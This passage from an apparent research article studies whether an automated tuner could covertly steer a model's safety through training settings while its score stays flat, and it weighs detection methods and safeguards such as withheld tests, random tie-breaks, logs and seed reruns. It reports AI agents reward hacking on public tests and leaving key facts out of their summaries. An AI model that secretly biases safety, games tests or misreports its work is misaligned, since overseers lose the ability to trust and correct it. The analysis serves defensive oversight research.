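If the correlation were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the misdirected tuner would shift safety by 4.5 points and the tuner with a preference would shift it by 3.4. When better scores are closely linked to worse behaviour, simply pursuing the score can do more harm than deliberately choosing between ties.

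A tuner could also shift behaviour somewhat by choosing the seed alone. If the unsafe rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the most extreme of 20 otherwise identical runs will be about 1.9 points from their average.

### Would anyone notice?

A developer who directly compares the chosen model with the old one has a reasonable chance of noticing a rise in the unsafe rate. If the rate starts at 5 per cent, a test needs about 390 prompts per model to detect a rise of 5.3 points and about 690 to detect a rise of 3.8, with the same power and false-alarm rate as before. If it starts at 45 per cent, the test needs about 1,390 and 2,700 prompts per model for the same two rises. Whether such a shift goes unnoticed therefore depends largely on whether anyone runs a large enough safety test.

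Attributing the change to the settings is harder. If results vary by one point between seeds, a comparison with one training run per setting and 1,055 prompts would detect a 3.8-point effect only a little more than half the time.

Showing that the tuner had a preference is harder still. An indifferent tuner that picks at random from 20 tied settings will pick the least safe one in 5 per cent of jobs, so a single bad choice proves very little, and a pattern over many jobs is better evidence. Across ten unrelated jobs, an indifferent tuner's average shift would usually stay within about 1.8 points of zero, compared with an expected 3.8 for a tuner with a preference and a mediocre safety test. But a misdirected tuner also errs consistently in one direction. To distinguish it from a tuner with a preference, the developer has to compare each choice with the alternatives that had the same score,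 because a misdirected tuner has no tendency to choose the less safe of two settings that really are tied.

### Is there direct evidence?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether an automated tuner can steer safety through training settings alone while its official score stays flat. Several results come close. Kim and colleagues cut Llama-2's attack success rate by choosing better training settings, with little change in its MT-Bench score, but people directed that search and safety was its stated purpose. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to search for an order of training problems that would delay reward hacking, and the order it found worked in real training runs. That search was automated, but it was openly aimed at safety and didn't hold an official score fixed.

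*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to choose safety reminders for the system prompt and the strength of a content filter. With only 24 trials, each tested on ten prompts per dataset, Optuna found configurations similar to the best ones from a full grid search. This supports the idea that a rough safety measurement can guide a search. But Optuna was set to improve safety, the model's weights never changed, and jailbreaks still often succeeded under many configurations.

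Studies of sabotage, such as *RSI Control* (2026), also cover actions such as work on data and reward models, so they don't show what a tuner could do through settings alone. The agents that Epoch AI observed inflated the score they had been assigned, which is good evidence that a tuner may mislead its developers about the headline metric but only weakly suggests that it would secretly favour a particular safety outcome. For now, the evidence best supports the case of a misdirected tuner, since experiments have shown that worse behaviour can earn a higher score and that agents pursue the scores they are given.

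A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent many sets of equally scoring settings whose safety effects they had already measured, ask it to maximize the score, and check whether its choices correlated with safety.

### Safety limits inside the search

Developers can include safety in the rule that selects a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against selecting models on reward alone when safety matters, because a model with slightly less reward and far fewer violations may be better to deploy. A simple rule is to choose the setting with the best headline metric among those whose unsafe rate stays below a limit.

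The limit mainly addresses the misdirected tuner, which can no longer raise its score through an unlimited loss of safety. It also rejects some of the unsafe settings that an indifferent tuner would choose by accident. A tuner with a preference can still choose the least safe setting that passes, though the limit caps how far it can shift behaviour.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SoL-Pi*, used this kind of rule when an AI agent redesigned the software around a coding model to make it cheaper to run. Before the search began, they fixed the capability measures and how much each could fall, and kept both outside the agent's control. A change's savings counted only if it stayed within every limit. But the small losses allowed for each change can add up. The version that combined all four accepted changes cut costs by a third but scored 42.0 on the final benchmark, compared with 44.8 for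 the original. Some of that gap may be noise.

A limit on *average* safety has another weakness. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that it can hide severe damage on a minority of prompts. Suppose a developer allows the loss on safe answers to rise by 0.1 on average. A model passes if 5 per cent of the examples get worse by 2 and the rest don't change at all. They propose limiting the share of examples that get noticeably worse:

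$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

Here $\Delta\ell_i$ is the increase in loss on safety example $i$, $\tau$ is the largest acceptable increase, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that may exceed it. In their main experiments, $\tau$ was 0.1 and $\alpha$ was 5 per cent, so the model in the example would pass, but would fail with one more damaged example. They apply the condition during training, but a tuner could also use it to reject finished models.

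The main drawback is having to test every candidate instead of only the winner. With 20 candidates and 1,055 prompts each, that means generating and judging 21,100 answers. A smaller test lets some unsafe models through. If the limit is 8 per cent and the test has 440 prompts, a model with a true unsafe rate of 10 per cent has about one chance in twelve of passing. If a search proposes 20 such models, at least one will probably pass. Using safety scores inside the search also gives a tuner with a preference the information it needs to steer behaviour. Telling the tuner only whether a candidate passed reduces this problem.

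### Tests withheld from the tuner

A separate safety test of the final model, using prompts the tuner has never had access to, catches many of these lucky passes. It applies to all three tuners because it measures how the model behaves, regardless of why the tuner chose it.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on three kinds of prediction task, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but was useless on hidden data. Judges classified 57.1 per cent of the runs as reward hacking. In the tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 for these runs and 0.012 for the others. The judges could see the hidden results, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show that the public scores were badly misleading.

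Instructions were much less effective than the hidden data. An explicit warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate by only about six percentage points. When Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, the rate didn't fall (56.3 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent without the request).

A withheld safety test takes little work to run because it is used only on the final model, but keeping it withheld is harder. If a developer sends a failed model back to the tuner and repeats the same test until one passes, the test gradually becomes part of the search. Liu and colleagues avoided this by freezing the candidate and the acceptance rule before the test. They rejected a candidate if it failed and never returned the result to the agent. The drawback is that a failure at the end can waste the whole search.

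### Taking the tie-break away

A developer can also let the tuner search but have an outside program choose at random among all the settings whose scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the calculation above, the expected shift caused by a tuner with a preference then falls from 5.3 points to zero.

Random choice takes almost no extra computation. It may lower the headline score slightly, but by no more than the developer has already decided to treat as noise. It doesn't correct a misdirected tuner or reduce the accidental effects of an indifferent one. It also selects only from the settings the tuner proposed, so if all 20 candidates shift behaviour in the same direction, the chosen one will too.

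Keeping the default setting unless a change clearly improves the score gives the tuner even less discretion. A setting that affects safety but not the score then stays at its default. However, this rule also rejects small real improvements along with the noise. LinkedIn's loop similarly keeps the current best model after a round without improvement, and one of Amazon's systems requires a minimum gain before it accepts a change.

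The developer could also choose the safest of the tied settings. By the same selection calculation, with 20 ties and a safety test of reliability 0.5, the expected improvement is 3.8 points without lowering the headline metric. The chosen setting then needs a fresh safety test, because its measured advantage will be about twice the real one.

### Complete logs

A log of every attempt shows developers which alternatives the tuner rejected, which is most useful for detecting a tuner that consistently favours certain settings. If a tuner picked at random among 20 tied settings in each of three jobs, it would choose the least safe one all three times in about 1 in 8,000 cases, so that pattern would suggest a bias. Logs can also show after the fact that a misdirected tuner's score rose as refusals fell. Logging doesn't prevent either problem, and it helps only if someone reads the logs.

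The surrounding software has to keep the record, because an agent's summary may leave out what matters, as Epoch AI found. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) uses two logs for an agent that tunes spacecraft controllers, one for successful experiments and one for every proposal, including failures. Before each experiment, the agent must state its hypothesis and what result would count as failure.

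Keeping usable records takes some discipline. Of the 10,469 experiments Li analysed, only 1,337 had configuration records complete enough for the main analyses, mostly because earlier experiments used older formats. Assessing safety also requires testing the rejected models, not just recording their settings. Storing 20 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes about 320 gigabytes, which costs little compared with training them. Testing all 20 takes as much work as applying a safety limit during the search, but developers could test the models from only a random sample of jobs.

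### Reruns with default settings and several seeds

To tell whether the tuner's settings caused a change in safety, developers have to retrain with both the chosen and the default settings, using several seeds for each. This comparison identifies changes that an indifferent tuner produced by chance, and it measures the harm from a misdirected one. It can't show by itself whether the tuner chose a setting for its effect on safety, because a setting that reliably weakens refusals will do so on every seed, whatever the reason for choosing it.

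Jain and Linares include similar checks for the headline metric in their process. They measure how much the score varies between seeds, retrain the best configuration with fresh seeds, and then undo the agent's edits one at a time to find out which ones contribute to the result. If an edit doesn't improve the score, the setting it changed can go back to its default value. If developers also test safety at this stage, they can find an edit that affects only safety and remove it without reducing performance.

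This safeguard takes the most compute. If the unsafe rate varies between seeds by one point, one run with each setting can reliably detect only effects of about four points or more, even with unlimited prompts. Five runs with each setting lower that limit to 1.8 points, but that means ten training runs. Ten runs of a small LoRA fine-tune may take an afternoon, but one of Amazon's systems took between 9 and 19 hours per run on several graphics processors, and no developer will repeat a full-scale pretraining run ten times. Undoing eight edits separately, with three seeds for each, would take another 24 runs.
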